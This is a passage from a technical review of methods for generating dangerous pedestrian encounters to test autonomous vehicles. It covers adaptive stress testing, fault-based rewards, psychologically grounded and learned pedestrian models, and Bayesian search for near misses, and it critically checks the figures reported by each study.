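The neural network found a collision with a better reward than tree search did in every scenario. It needed less than 1% as many calls in the first and third scenarios but 43% as many in the second, where the paper's claim of less than 1% doesn't hold. These percentages are based on the average number of calls for a single tree search multiplied by 100, to allow for repeating the search until the result is trustworthy. A single run took about 4.9 million calls in the first scenario and 16 million in the third, roughly six and 16 times as many as the neural network. In the second, it took 18,500, compared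 with the network's 800,000. The tree-search count stops at the first collision, so the two methods' counts aren't quite comparable.

The second pedestrian doubles the number of choices at each step from six to twelve. Tree search needed 3.3 times as many calls as in the first scenario, and the neural network only 1.25 times as many. Tree search needed so many more partly because it chooses a single random seed for both pedestrians at each step, so it can't change one pedestrian's movement without changing the other's. In its solution, the pedestrian the car doesn't hit suddenly accelerates across the road, whereas in the neural network's solution that pedestrian turns slightly and then walks on steadily.

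Tree search also never quite reduced the sensor errors to zero. Removing them from its solution to the first scenario would improve the reward from −131 to −71, close to the neural network's −62, so most of the difference in that scenario comes from small errors that weren't necessary for the collision.

### Collisions that teach the developer nothing

The starting positions largely determine how strangely the pedestrian has to behave. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer describe a car that starts 35 metres from the crossing at 11.2 metres a second, so it would arrive after 3.1 seconds if it didn't brake. In the second scenario, the pedestrian starts 4 metres from the middle of the lane and reaches it after 2.9 seconds at 1.4 metres a second, so they only have to keep walking to be hit. A pedestrian who starts 2 metres away reaches the middle after 1.4 seconds and would normally be clear of the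 car. To be hit, that pedestrian has to linger or turn towards the car. In the tree-search solution, they almost stop and then veer into it.

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues blame the car only in the second scenario. They say it should have watched people approaching the kerb, and they suggest extending the area it monitors beyond the edge of the road. In the other two scenarios, they blame the pedestrian and find nothing to improve in the driving software, so those searches succeeded by their own measure without helping the developer.

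Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, identify two faults in adaptive stress testing. It finds collisions that no car could avoid, such as a pedestrian running into a stationary vehicle, and it keeps finding the same kind of collision. They address each fault with a change to the reward.

### Counting only the car's mistakes

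Corso and colleagues determine who is at fault using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules from Mobileye, Intel's driving-technology company. The rules specify the minimum safe distance between two road users, both along the road and sideways, and what each must do once both distances are too short. If everyone followed the rules, there would be no collisions. A road user who breaks them after a situation becomes dangerous is responsible for the resulting crash.

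For a car approaching something that isn't moving along the road, the safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b

where v is the car's speed, ρ its response time, a the most it might accelerate before responding, and b the braking it must then apply. Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero, since their simulated car has no delay, and the braking to 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. At 11.1 metres a second, the safe distance is then 9.0 metres. With a response time of half a second and their value for acceleration, it would be 15.5 metres. The team warns that such settings affect which failures the search finds.

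The required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a pedestrian is already close to the car's path and the car comes too near along the road, the car must brake. If the car is already too near along the road when the pedestrian closes in from the side, the car only has to avoid moving sideways towards them. This avoids blaming a driver when someone runs into the car from the side. But it could also excuse a car that fails to respond to people at the kerb until it is too close, the fault found in the crosswalk experiment. Corso and colleagues use only a subset of the rules, covering distances along and across the road.

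The new reward counts a collision as a success only if the car behaved improperly in more than a chosen fraction of the time steps. If the threshold is 20%, a collision after 50 steps counts only if the car behaved improperly in at least 11 of them. When a run ends without such a collision, the reward also depends on the fraction of improper steps. The reward is meant to steer the search towards runs in which the car was already making mistakes. As printed, though, the formula gives a larger penalty when the car misbehaves more, which works against that aim, so the sign is worth checking before implementing the method.

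Corso and colleagues trained two searches, one with the original reward and one with the new reward, each with a single pedestrian. They then sampled 1,000 action sequences from each and kept those that ended in a collision. With the original reward, the most common collisions were ones where the car had done nothing wrong. In one, the pedestrian walks into the side of the passing car. With the new reward, the car broke the rules in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run.

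In the example from the new search, sensor errors cause the car to fail to stop for a pedestrian walking out in front of it. A developer can respond by, for instance, making pedestrian tracking more robust. However, the search also chose the sensor errors. If no real sensor would make them, the collision is as artificial as one in which a pedestrian walks into a parked car. Using formal rules to assign blame therefore doesn't remove the need for realistic probabilities.

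Karunakaran, Berrio and colleagues (2022), in *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification*, use the same safe distance to measure danger, without considering who was at fault. They reward the search for each time step in which the car is closer to the pedestrian than that distance, and add rewards for a small final distance and for a collision. They use the search to test CARLA's emergency braking system.

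Their search sets the starting positions, the pedestrian's speed and acceleration, and the weather before each run, so the pedestrian can't swerve towards the car halfway across. Walking speed comes from a distribution with a mean of 1.46 metres a second. The search can't test manoeuvres such as turning back, but it avoids much of the strange behaviour that a step-by-step search can produce. It also has fewer possible tests to cover. The paper estimates about 249,000, although multiplying the number of values listed for each setting (10, 10, 25, 4 and 10) gives exactly 100,000. Running all 100,000 at a minute each would take about ten weeks, so a guided search is still useful.

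### Rewarding new kinds of failure

To address the second fault, repetition, Corso and colleagues give a larger reward for a collision the further its path lies from those of collisions already found. To compare two paths, they divide each into the same number of segments, take the average position in each segment, and average the distances between corresponding positions. If two paths are 1, 2 and 3 metres apart in three segments, their dissimilarity is 2 metres.

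They tested this with two cars, one behind the other, approaching a crossing with a pedestrian on each side. A failure meant that the front car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the car behind. Both searches used Monte Carlo tree search with the same number of iterations and returned 25 failures.

| Cause of the failure | Original reward | Reward for dissimilar failures |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moved too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
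| Front car came too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Rear car came too close to the front car | 0 | 6 |

With the original reward, the front car stopped well before the crossing every time, and a pedestrian then walked up to the car. The search with the new reward found two faults that the first search had missed. Ten of the 25 results could help a developer.

The pedestrian still caused most of the failures, because different paths can have the same cause. Walking into a stationary car from the left and walking into it from the right are far apart on the map, but neither exposes a problem with the car. Combining the two rewards would help, since the safety rules could remove these cases before the search compared paths. Corso and colleagues left that for later work. The experiment covers one simple driving program, and the counts come from a single comparison, so the share of useful failures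 could be quite different for a better driving program.

### Whose idea of probable behaviour?

The pedestrian model still determines which behaviour counts as probable. The crosswalk experiment uses a Gaussian distribution centred on zero acceleration, so a pedestrian who walks steadily into the car's path incurs no penalty.

A child who has been standing still and runs after a ball might reach 3 metres a second within a second. If the standard deviation is 0.3 metres per second squared, the child is ten standard deviations from the expected behaviour at each step of the sprint. The search would therefore rank the steady walker far above the child, although engineers have good reason to test for both. A more accurate model would make the child's run more likely when there is a ball in the road, and make a pedestrian less likely to keep walking when the car is in plain view.

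Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, make the pedestrian move more smoothly. In the original model, the acceleration at each step is independent of the last, so a pedestrian could jerk forwards and backwards several times a second. They use a Gaussian process, which makes accelerations at nearby moments similar. With their settings, accelerations 0.2 seconds apart have a correlation of 0.88, and those a second apart only 0.04. The pedestrian still doesn't react to the car.

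Their search looks for a short rule that leads to a collision, such as "the pedestrian always accelerates by this amount", which is easier for an engineer to understand than a long list of movements. They ran it twice at the same crossing with different assumptions about the sensors. With fairly accurate sensors, the search found a pedestrian whose acceleration stayed below 0.03 metres per second squared in each direction. The pedestrian kept an almost constant speed and direction and collided with the car as it passed. The team then raised the standard deviation of the position error from 0.2 metres to 1 metre, and that of the velocity error from 0.5 to 1 metre per second. This time the search found a different failure, in which a sensor error made the car misjudge the pedestrian's position.

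The driving program and the street were the same in both runs. A developer might make the car watch the pavement after seeing only the first result, or improve its tracking after seeing only the second. Both rules caused a collision in every sampled run, compared with 13% and 8% for a method that made large disturbances more common. Those rates measure how efficient the search is but don't help an engineer decide which set of assumptions is right.

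Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer state that the method requires accurate models of everyone in the scene. One way to get closer to this accuracy is to learn from data what is plausible. In *Safety-Critical Scenario Generation Via Reinforcement Learning Based Editing*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) build a scenario by adding road users or changing their paths one at a time. Their reward combines risk with plausibility, which they judge with generative models (programs that learn the patterns in existing data). Another option is to search within a model of human crossing behaviour, so that the pedestrian's reactions to traffic limit the search.

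### Work from 2025 and 2026

More recent methods have the same goals but use larger models of traffic. *SaFeR* (2026) represents movement as a sequence of small standard pieces, much as a language model represents text. A model of ordinary traffic assigns a probability to each possible next piece, and the method chooses a dangerous one from among the probable pieces, provided that the tested car can still avoid a collision. It learns from stored driving data when a collision is still avoidable. The Bristol precondition zone also excludes unavoidable collisions, but it uses a fixed distance that suits only one speed and one road.

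Crash records offer a different check on realism. In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a program to represent behaviour numerically, first on ordinary driving logs and then on a small set of real crashes with paths estimated from video. They use this program instead of handwritten scores to choose dangerous paths that resemble those in real crashes. Driving programs trained against the resulting scenarios succeeded more often, by 9.2% on average across seven evaluations. This is good evidence that the scenarios are useful for training, and indirect evidence that they are realistic. *KG-ASG* (2026) also starts from knowledge of past collisions, and aims to make clear what each vehicle contributed to each generated crash.

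*Adv-BMT* (2025) starts with a possible collision and works backwards, generating the movements that could have led to it and discarding those that break rules on realistic motion. This avoids the long early phase in which a search finds no collisions. But its adversaries are all vehicles, and the paper lists pedestrians and cyclists as future work. A pedestrian version would need different rules on realistic motion, because someone on foot can stop or turn round almost instantly.

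*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) includes a scenario in which a pedestrian suddenly emerges from behind an obstruction, and also stages it with a real car. Such a pedestrian doesn't need to seek a collision, because the car and the pedestrian can't see each other until late.

Pu and colleagues' method differs most from the suicidal pedestrian because both the driver and the pedestrian try to avoid the crash. These agents first learn evasive movements from real near misses and then continue to learn in CARLA. They take over from CARLA's own controls when a measure of time to collision falls below five seconds. The method produced more than 198,000 encounters across eight combinations of location and crossing direction.

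## Pedestrian models built to behave like people

Some researchers try to reproduce how people cross a road, from the first look at the traffic to the last step. Like the pedestrians of Pu and colleagues, the agents in these models are designed to cross safely, so danger comes mostly from bad timing or misjudgement. COMMOTIONS, a model from the University of Leeds, generates their behaviour by combining existing theories from psychology. In other models, pedestrians learn by trial and error within human limits on sight and movement, or their behaviour starts from recordings of near misses.

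### A pedestrian assembled from psychological theories

In *Explaining human interactions on the road*, Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023) built the COMMOTIONS model around five behaviours that researchers had observed in traffic. Drivers speed up to claim priority, and brake harder than necessary to encourage a pedestrian to cross. Pedestrians slow down before crossing ahead of a car, whether or not it is yielding, and often set off before a yielding car has stopped. The team tested which combinations of theories could reproduce all five.

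At each time step, the simulated pedestrian estimates the car's distance from how far below the horizon it appears. The error grows with distance, and a Kalman filter, a standard method for smoothing noisy measurements, combines successive estimates. The pedestrian then compares possible changes in walking speed. The value of each depends on whether it would be better to cross before or after the car, and on how likely the driver is to give way. Reward at any moment is

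k₁v − k₂v² − k₃a²

where v is the pedestrian's speed, a is acceleration and the three constants are positive. Progress therefore earns points, while hurrying and abrupt changes cost effort. The model adds up these rewards over the expected future, counting later ones less.

The pedestrian doesn't act on a single estimate. Evidence builds up over time, according to

V ← (1 − Δt/T)V + (Δt/T)Ṽ

where Ṽ is the latest estimate of an action's value, V is the running value, Δt is the time step and T sets how quickly V changes. The pedestrian changes speed only when the running value of doing so exceeds that of carrying on by a set threshold. Suppose Δt is 0.1 seconds and T is 0.5, so V moves a fifth of the way towards the latest estimate at each step. If a car begins to brake and the value of crossing jumps from 0 to 1, while that of waiting stays at 0, a pedestrian with a threshold of 0.6 sets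 off after half a second. One with a threshold of 0.8 takes 0.8 seconds.

Imperfect eyesight explained why pedestrians hesitate in front of a car that isn't yielding. Suppose the car is five seconds away, crossing takes four seconds, and the pedestrian's estimate of the car's arrival time may be off by 1.5 seconds in either direction. Overestimating the gap hardly changes the value of crossing, but underestimating it by that much makes crossing appear to end in a collision. On average, crossing therefore looks worse than it is, and the pedestrian slows down. Adding noise to the decision instead of to perception made pedestrians speed up as often as they slowed down.

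Settings such as the amount of visual noise and the decision threshold differ between individuals. To create a varied population, Markkula and colleagues sampled up to 5,000 combinations of settings for each of the more complex versions of the model. They kept the combinations with which the model hesitated as people do and completed test encounters without a collision.

Two experiments compared the model with people. In a virtual-reality room, 60 people decided whether to cross between two approaching cars. When the second car yielded, some set off early and others waited until it had almost stopped. Only versions of the model with both filtered perception and a gradual build-up of evidence reproduced this pattern. In the other experiment, 32 drivers and 32 pedestrians met in a shared virtual street, 1,280 times in all. The model predicted well how often the pedestrian went first at different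 time gaps, with and without a zebra crossing.

The paired experiment is stronger evidence than the virtual-reality results, because the team had used those results to choose between versions of the model. But both comparisons left out individuals who got stuck at the kerb, so the agreement applies only to the rest.

### COMMOTIONS against CARLA's pedestrian

Wang and colleagues added the COMMOTIONS pedestrian to CARLA and compared it with the built-in one. In a zebra-crossing test, a car driven by either Autoware or CARLA's own driving system approached at 30 km/h from 6, 10, 14 or 18 seconds away. For each combination of driving system and time gap, they ran the test 20 times with the CARLA pedestrian and 20 times with COMMOTIONS, using five COMMOTIONS individuals four times each.

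| Measure | COMMOTIONS pedestrian | CARLA pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | None with either driving system | Several, mostly at 10 to 14 seconds |
| Crossing ahead of the car | About 10% at 6 seconds, nearly 100% at 18 | No clear trend |
| Sudden braking by CARLA's driving system | Below 20% at every time gap | Above 80% at 6 seconds |
| Post-encroachment time (PET) | Rises with the time gap, almost never below 1.5 seconds | Varies widely, several values below 1.5 seconds at 14 seconds |

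The rising acceptance rate is the best evidence of realism here. CARLA's pedestrian checks only for nearby vehicles, and often crossed ahead of CARLA's car even when the car was 6 seconds away. The COMMOTIONS figure for 6 seconds is also plausible. Its pedestrian starts 2 metres back from the kerb and takes about 1.4 seconds to reach it, so the gap at the kerb is about 4.6 seconds. The gap-acceptance formula in Muktadir's jaywalker gives 13% for a gap of that length. This is only a rough check, because the formula comes from other roads and the COMMOTIONS figure also depends on whether the car brakes.

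COMMOTIONS pedestrians had no collisions in 160 runs, but their true collision rate could be as high as 1.9% even if those runs were independent. Four runs of the same individual also give less information than runs of four different people would. Some of the difference from CARLA's pedestrian may be due to starting position, because CARLA placed that pedestrian at the nearest point on its own network of paths, which wasn't always the intended spot.

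Wang and colleagues also treat gentler braking as a sign of a more human-like encounter. But braking would also be gentle if the pedestrian waited for every car to pass, so this result means little without the acceptance rates.

### Learning to cross within human limits

The COMMOTIONS team wrote the pedestrian's decision process by hand. Computational rationality instead derives behaviour from the assumption that people do about as well as their eyes, brains and bodies allow. Researchers specify these limits and a reward, and use reinforcement learning to find the behaviour that earns the most reward within the limits. Wang, who was also lead author on the CARLA comparison, applies this idea to road crossing in a doctoral thesis, *Modelling Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

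Wang first modelled pedestrians' imperfect eyesight. A pedestrian with perfect sight, who cared only about crossing quickly and safely, would accept every gap above a certain length and none below it, whereas real acceptance rates rise gradually as gaps lengthen. *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024) accounts for the effects of the car's time to arrival and speed by adding visual noise. Giving the simplest version of the model only a dislike of looming, the rapid growth of an approaching car in the pedestrian's view, did not change its acceptance rates. *Modeling Pedestrian Crossing Behavior* (2024) adds the mechanics of walking, so that the pedestrian weighs time pressure against effort.

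These early models cover simple crossings. Wang, Ebel and colleagues, a separate team, extended the approach to busy roads with several lanes in CARLA. Their pedestrian observes at most the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, within 70 metres, and estimates their distance, speed and acceleration from noisy measurements. It also knows how long it has been crossing, its own speed, the length of the crossing, and its position and current lane. Every 0.3 seconds it chooses one of four actions:

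| Action | Speed | Extra cost in points |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | None |
| Walk | 1.2 m/s | None |
| Run | 3 m/s | 0.5 |
| Step back | 2 m/s backwards | 0.1 |

A change of action takes effect after a random delay with a mean of 0.35 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.15 seconds. If a danger appears just after the pedestrian has made a decision, the response starts about 0.65 seconds later, by which time a car at 50 km/h has travelled 9 metres.

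The limits on sight may be too strict. At 50 km/h, a car 70 metres away arrives in five seconds, but walking across four 3.5-metre lanes takes nearly twelve. A simulated pedestrian can therefore set off when no car is within view and still meet one in the middle of the road, although a real person could have seen it approaching.

The paper also sets the visual noise to 0.1 without giving a unit. Someone whose eyes are 1.6 metres above the ground looks down at a car 50 metres away at an angle of 1.8 degrees. An error of 0.1 degrees would change the estimated distance by about 2.7 metres. An error of 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees, would make a single glance almost useless for judging distance.

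### How much risk the rewards allow

The pedestrian earns 40 points for getting across and up to 5 for progress across the road. It loses 120 points for a collision, 3 for a near miss and 0.02 for every tenth of a second that passes.

These numbers determine how much risk the pedestrian will take. The pedestrian loses 2 points by waiting ten seconds. A successful crossing earns 45 points, including those for progress, which is about 165 more than a collision. Waiting ten seconds for a safer gap therefore raises the expected score only if it reduces the chance of a collision by more than 2/165, or 1.2 percentage points. The modelled pedestrian would thus accept a 1% risk of a collision to save ten seconds, which few people would do.

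The discount factor of 0.99 makes the pedestrian even more impatient. If it applies once per decision, a reward ten seconds later counts for 28% less. Wang, Ebel and colleagues acknowledge that part of the behaviour depends on rewards they chose rather than estimated from human data. They also haven't yet removed the human limits one at a time, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour comes from those limits and how much from the rewards.

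### The ten crossing behaviours

The team tested the trained pedestrian on ten known behaviours. Several results are odds ratios, the factors by which the odds of a behaviour change from one level of traffic density to the next. For example, if 40% of pedestrians hesitated in light traffic, an odds ratio of 11.7 would mean that about 89% hesitated in medium traffic.

| Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|
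| Hesitating before entering the road | Odds rise 11.7-fold per density level |
| Becoming impatient | More pedestrians have accepted the same short gap as time passes |
| Accepting longer gaps more often | Same direction as in human data |
| Accepting more gaps when the car is faster | Same direction as in human data |
| Starting sooner when a yielding car approaches slowly | Same direction as in human data |
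| Starting sooner when a yielding car stops further away | Same direction as in human data |
| Abandoning a crossing | Odds rise 2.8-fold per density level |
| Running or stepping back from danger | Odds rise 1.1-fold for running and 2.3-fold for stepping back |
| Crossing all lanes in one go in light traffic | Becomes less common as density rises |
| Crossing lane by lane in dense traffic | Odds rise 2.3-fold per density level |

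The results for gaps and yielding cars are the most convincing, because the team controlled the approaching vehicle, ran 100 trials per condition and compared the outcomes with human data. But the simulated pedestrian sets off at different times from the people in the experiment, partly because it starts from a different place.

The results for traffic density have a more serious problem, because a pedestrian's hesitation raises the measured density. Wang, Ebel and colleagues define density as the number of vehicles that pass near the crossing during a run, with up to two counting as low and eight or more as high. A run lasts longer if the pedestrian hesitates, so more vehicles pass. On a road with one car every five seconds, a run counts as low density if the pedestrian crosses within eight seconds and meets one or two cars, but as high density if the pedestrian waits 40 seconds and meets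 eight. Some of the link between traffic and hesitation therefore comes from the definition, as does some of the link between traffic and abandoned or lane-by-lane crossings, which also take longer. Measuring density in vehicles per minute would avoid this.

Two other entries add little. Any crossing that isn't lane by lane counts as crossing in one go, so those two behaviours amount to a single test. The increase in running is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

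### What the collision rates show

Over 10,000 runs, the pedestrian crossed successfully in 82.3%, ran out of time in 10.2% and had a collision in 7.5%. CARLA's built-in pedestrian had a collision in 23.3% of 2,000 runs in the same traffic. The team had set the vehicles not to yield to pedestrians, although they could still slow down for traffic lights or other vehicles.

With this many runs, chance cannot explain the difference. The trained pedestrian avoids cars better than CARLA's, which is unsurprising, since it lost 120 points for every collision during training. It kept most of this ability on a map it had never encountered, where 9.5% of runs ended in a collision. Further training on that map reduced this to 8.2%.

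A lower collision rate doesn't by itself make a pedestrian more realistic, since one that never left the pavement would have no collisions. Wang, Ebel and colleagues argue that their model's collision rate is much closer to human data than CARLA's, but they give no human rate for traffic that never yields. At a rate of 7.5%, someone who crossed four roads a day would have a collision about twice a week. Both simulated pedestrians therefore collide far more often than people do in ordinary life, and the comparison can't separate the pedestrian's errors from the effect of drivers who never give way.

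### Learning from recorded near misses

Rewards chosen by a designer may not reproduce how people behave in the last seconds before a crash. Pu and colleagues learned this behaviour from drone recordings of cars turning right at city junctions while people crossed. The 336 encounters contain 9,443 time steps of 0.1 seconds, an average of about 2.8 seconds each.

The team trained a driver model and a pedestrian model together. Each takes as input its own speed and the other's relative position and speed, then sets its own forward and sideways acceleration. During training on the recordings, both lose points when their speed differs from the real person's.

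The agents then continue to learn in CARLA, where they lose 200 points for a collision and gain 100 for reaching the destination (both before weighting). This exposes them to situations missing from the recordings, but it could replace human habits with whatever works best in the simulator. To limit this, the team keeps some real encounters in the training data, continues to reward realistic speeds and halves the learning rate.

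Pu and colleagues trained their model on 269 encounters and tested it on the other 67. The average displacement error was 7.2 centimetres, and the error at the final moment was 14.2 centimetres. Without the training in CARLA, the errors were 7.8 and 15.6 centimetres, so nearly all of the accuracy comes from the recordings. Five other methods, which they calibrated or trained on the same data, had average errors of 82 to 211 centimetres.

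This is strong evidence that the model can continue a recorded near miss, but weaker evidence that the pedestrian would respond like a person to different driving software, because the agents predicted encounters similar to those in the training data. Markkula and colleagues also warn that training a model to minimise this kind of error doesn't guarantee human-like interaction.

Pu and colleagues then generated 198,157 encounters, which took about 812 hours of computing, or 15 seconds for each one they kept. They spent much of that time on runs they discarded because they weren't dangerous enough. The team measured danger with a version of time to collision that allows for curved paths. The median of the lowest value in each encounter was 2.01 seconds in both the real and the generated data, and the quartiles differed by 0.02 seconds.

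The close match is encouraging, but the real data came from the same set of recordings as the training examples. The formal test of equivalence also needs checking, because the paper estimates the distance between the two distributions at 0.015 seconds but gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.025 to 0.090, which doesn't contain the estimate.

The model also leaves out the decision to cross, which COMMOTIONS includes. In CARLA, the pedestrian starts crossing at a randomly chosen speed of 1 to 4 metres a second. The learned behaviour covers only how people escape danger, and it takes over only when a collision is less than five seconds away.

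### The Turing test

Pu and colleagues also asked 51 people with a background in transport to rate, from 1 to 5, how realistic the encounters in 12 videos were. The videos showed four dangerous encounters from above, each in three versions: real movements replayed in CARLA, movements from the learned model, and CARLA's default behaviour. Participants didn't know which version they were watching. The team excluded seven people whose ratings were erratic or nearly all the same, which left 44.

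CARLA's videos averaged between 2.29 and 2.57, and the learned model's between 3.96 and 4.08. The learned model's average was 0.01 points below the real encounters', with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 below to 0.16 above. The team had decided to treat differences of less than 0.5 points as equivalent. This margin is generous, almost a third of the gap between CARLA and the real encounters, but the learned model would also have counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.2.

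The main weakness is the small number of videos. Even if a fifth of the generated encounters looked absurd, four chosen at random would all look fine 41% of the time. More raters would not solve this. The earlier experiments with crowds also showed that people can mistake simulated walking for real walking, although transport experts may be better judges.

Participants also rated the car and the pedestrian together. Pu and colleagues attribute CARLA's low scores partly to how its cars brake, so the scores don't show how much worse its pedestrians are. In a test, the driving software would replace the learned driver, and the encounter might look less natural.

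### Training the pedestrians and the car together

Wang's thesis describes a driver model and a pedestrian model that are trained together, so that each adapts to the other, under human limits on sight and movement. The models yield to each other and change speed smoothly, and their behaviour closely matches patterns in recordings of real traffic.

Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty*, trained a car alongside 12 pedestrians on a map with two junctions. A script chooses each pedestrian's route, and the pedestrian learns only when to go and when to wait. Each pedestrian also has a personality trait that the car can't observe, a jaywalking tendency between 0 and 1. When a pedestrian decides to go, the chance of crossing away from a crosswalk is a quarter of this number, or 12.5%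 on average.

The team also trained a car against scripted pedestrians who never waited, and then tested both cars with both kinds of pedestrian, 500 times each:

| Pedestrians in training | Pedestrians in the test | Car reached its goal | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | Scripted | 65% | 20% |
| Scripted | Learned | 65% | 16% |
| Learned with the car | Scripted | 76% | 16% |
| Learned with the car | Learned | 78% | 14% |

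Joint training reduced collisions from 20% to 14%, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but part of the reduction may come from the pedestrians. When the car trained against scripted pedestrians met the learned ones, its collision rate was 16%, although its driving software was the same. Pedestrians that learn to stay out of the car's way can therefore make it look safer in a test than it is.

Aryan and colleagues describe this waiting as emergent, but the pedestrians earned a bonus for waiting near a fast-approaching car. The team doesn't compare the pedestrians' behaviour with human data, and says it isn't claiming that joint training reflects how real pedestrians make decisions.

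The hidden trait creates situations that the car handles badly. Jaywalking made up 13% of crossings but 62% of collisions, so a jaywalker's crossing was about eleven times as likely as any other to end in a collision. Within 3 metres of a jaywalker, the car averaged 8.1 metres a second, compared with 5.4 near someone on a crosswalk. Aryan and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that the car hadn't anticipated the jaywalker.

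However, when the team removed jaywalking altogether, the collision rate fell only from 16% to 15%. If jaywalkers were involved in most collisions, the rate should have fallen much further, unless the car then hit about as many extra people on the crosswalks. The trait directly sets only the chance of jaywalking. It can also affect whether pedestrians go or wait, but Aryan and colleagues don't report whether reckless pedestrians wait less.

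### Why a realistic pedestrian seldom creates an edge case

A simulated pedestrian that behaves like a person avoids the situations an engineer wants to examine for most of the test. On the Bristol test road, a pedestrian with 3 metres to walk must set off when the car is about 3.5 to 4.5 seconds away to enter the precondition zone. A proximity agent with the right trigger distance does this every time. Muktadir's jaywalker formula gives only a 5% to 12% chance of setting off in gaps of that length, even if the pedestrian arrives at exactly the right moment.

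A pedestrian who misjudges the gap and steps out may still hurry or turn back, and the car may brake. These responses make a near miss less likely, which is why the COMMOTIONS pedestrian almost never produced a PET below 1.5 seconds. The 7.5% collision rate that Wang, Ebel and colleagues reported is much higher largely because the traffic didn't yield, and good driving software would avoid many of those collisions.

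Researchers can also remove dangerous behaviour when they choose which simulated people to keep. Markkula and colleagues ran each combination of settings five times in each of three encounters, and looked for pedestrians and drivers who didn't collide. A simulated person who collides in 20% of such encounters would have only a 3.5% chance of completing all 15 runs without a collision, while one who collides in 1% would have an 86% chance. This selection is sensible for a model of ordinary behaviour, but it removes most of the people who would be hardest for a car to deal with.

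Most of these models also leave out common sources of danger. COMMOTIONS doesn't include groups, eye contact or cultural differences. Wang, Ebel and colleagues leave out jaywalking, interaction between pedestrians and detailed reasoning about hidden vehicles, and all their pedestrians use the same policy. In both studies, a single pedestrian uses a marked crossing and pays attention to the traffic. A parked van that blocks the view, or a phone that distracts the pedestrian, could create an edge case even when the pedestrian behaves realistically.

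The human data are least informative about the rare decisions that matter most. Suppose simulated pedestrians step out in front of a car two seconds away in 1% of trials under one model and 0.1% under another. The first model would produce ten times as many of these encounters, but 100 trials often wouldn't be enough to distinguish the two, because there would be a 37% chance of seeing no encounters under the first and a 90% chance under the second.

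Even with a perfect model, finding near misses by random sampling would be slow. If one crossing in 1,000 led to a near miss, an engineer who drew the pedestrians and starting times at random would need about 100,000 runs to collect 100 near misses, which would take almost ten weeks at one minute per run.

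## Searching human-like models for dangerous encounters

An engineer can keep the pedestrians' behaviour human-like and search for the people and starting times most likely to lead to danger, instead of drawing them at random. For example, a slow, hesitant walker may cross safely when the car is 15 seconds away but only narrowly avoid it when it is seven seconds away. The search program chooses only how the encounter begins, and the pedestrian model produces every step after that. In adaptive stress testing, by contrast, the search program chooses every step the pedestrian takes, with a penalty for unlikely ones.

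### Each person's most dangerous moment

Wang and colleagues tried this with the COMMOTIONS pedestrian at a zebra crossing in CARLA. They drew 100 sets of model settings at random, each representing a person with particular eyesight, walking ability and decision-making. For each person p, a program then looked for the time to arrival (TTA) that gave the lowest post-encroachment time (PET):

minimise PET(p, TTA), with TTA between 6 and 18 seconds.

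TTA here is how many seconds away the car is when the simulator places the pedestrian 2 metres from the kerb. The car used CARLA's own driving system, which can run large batches of tests automatically.

The program used Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the lowest value of something that takes a long time to measure. After each run, the method fits a curve to the results so far, with a margin of uncertainty that widens where there are few results. Suppose that TTAs of 7, 10 and 16 seconds gave PETs of 2, 3 and 6 seconds. The next run might use a TTA of 6.5 seconds, because the curve falls towards shorter TTAs, or 13 seconds, because no run has tested a TTA between 10 and 16. The program could use up to 60 runs for each person, the first 15 at random TTAs, for a total of about 6,000 runs.

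Sixty evenly spaced TTAs would have been only 0.2 seconds apart, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such a grid would have worked here. They chose Bayesian optimisation because it remains practical when the search space is larger.

The search found a safety-critical PET, below 1.5 seconds, for eight of the 100 people.

### Why only some people, and only some of the time

A simplified calculation shows how these near misses arise. If the pedestrian crosses first and the car keeps its speed,

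PET ≈ TTA − hesitation − walking time.

The pedestrian starts 4 metres from the middle of the lane and takes 2.9 seconds to reach it at 1.4 metres a second. When the car is six seconds away, the PET is 3.1 seconds for someone who sets off at once and 1.1 seconds for someone who hesitates for two seconds. At a walking speed of 1 metre a second, hesitating for only half a second reduces the PET to the limit of 1.5 seconds. When the car is ten seconds away, the faster walker would have to hesitate for more than 5.6 seconds, and still decide to cross, for the PET to fall below that limit.

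This fits the results, in which low PETs typically occurred at TTAs of 6 to 10 seconds. Some cautious, slow walkers had their lowest PETs, of around 4 seconds, at TTAs above 15 seconds. With that much time, they set off later and walked more slowly.

Even the eight pedestrians with near misses had them only in some runs. The noise in a COMMOTIONS pedestrian's perception and decisions changes from run to run, so the same pedestrian may hesitate for half a second in one run and two seconds in the next.

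The program keeps each person's lowest PET from 60 varying runs, so it picks up rare events. The count of eight therefore doesn't separate dangerous people from safe ones. Someone with a 2% chance of a near miss in each run would have a 70% chance of at least one in 60 runs. Someone with a 1% chance would more likely than not have none, and would be counted among the other 92.

PET also doesn't reflect who goes first. A pedestrian who walks behind the car one second after it has passed has a PET of one second but is in little danger. Wang and colleagues record the order of crossing but apply the same 1.5-second limit to both orders. Their search leaves out pedestrians who arrive when the car is less than six seconds away. Few people would cross then, but those who did would probably be the hardest tests for the car.

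### Tuning the car's braking distance

Wang and colleagues then used the near misses to improve the car. CARLA's driving system makes an emergency stop when something is closer than a set braking distance, but it doesn't actively yield to pedestrians. The team tuned the braking distance between 4 and 25 metres.

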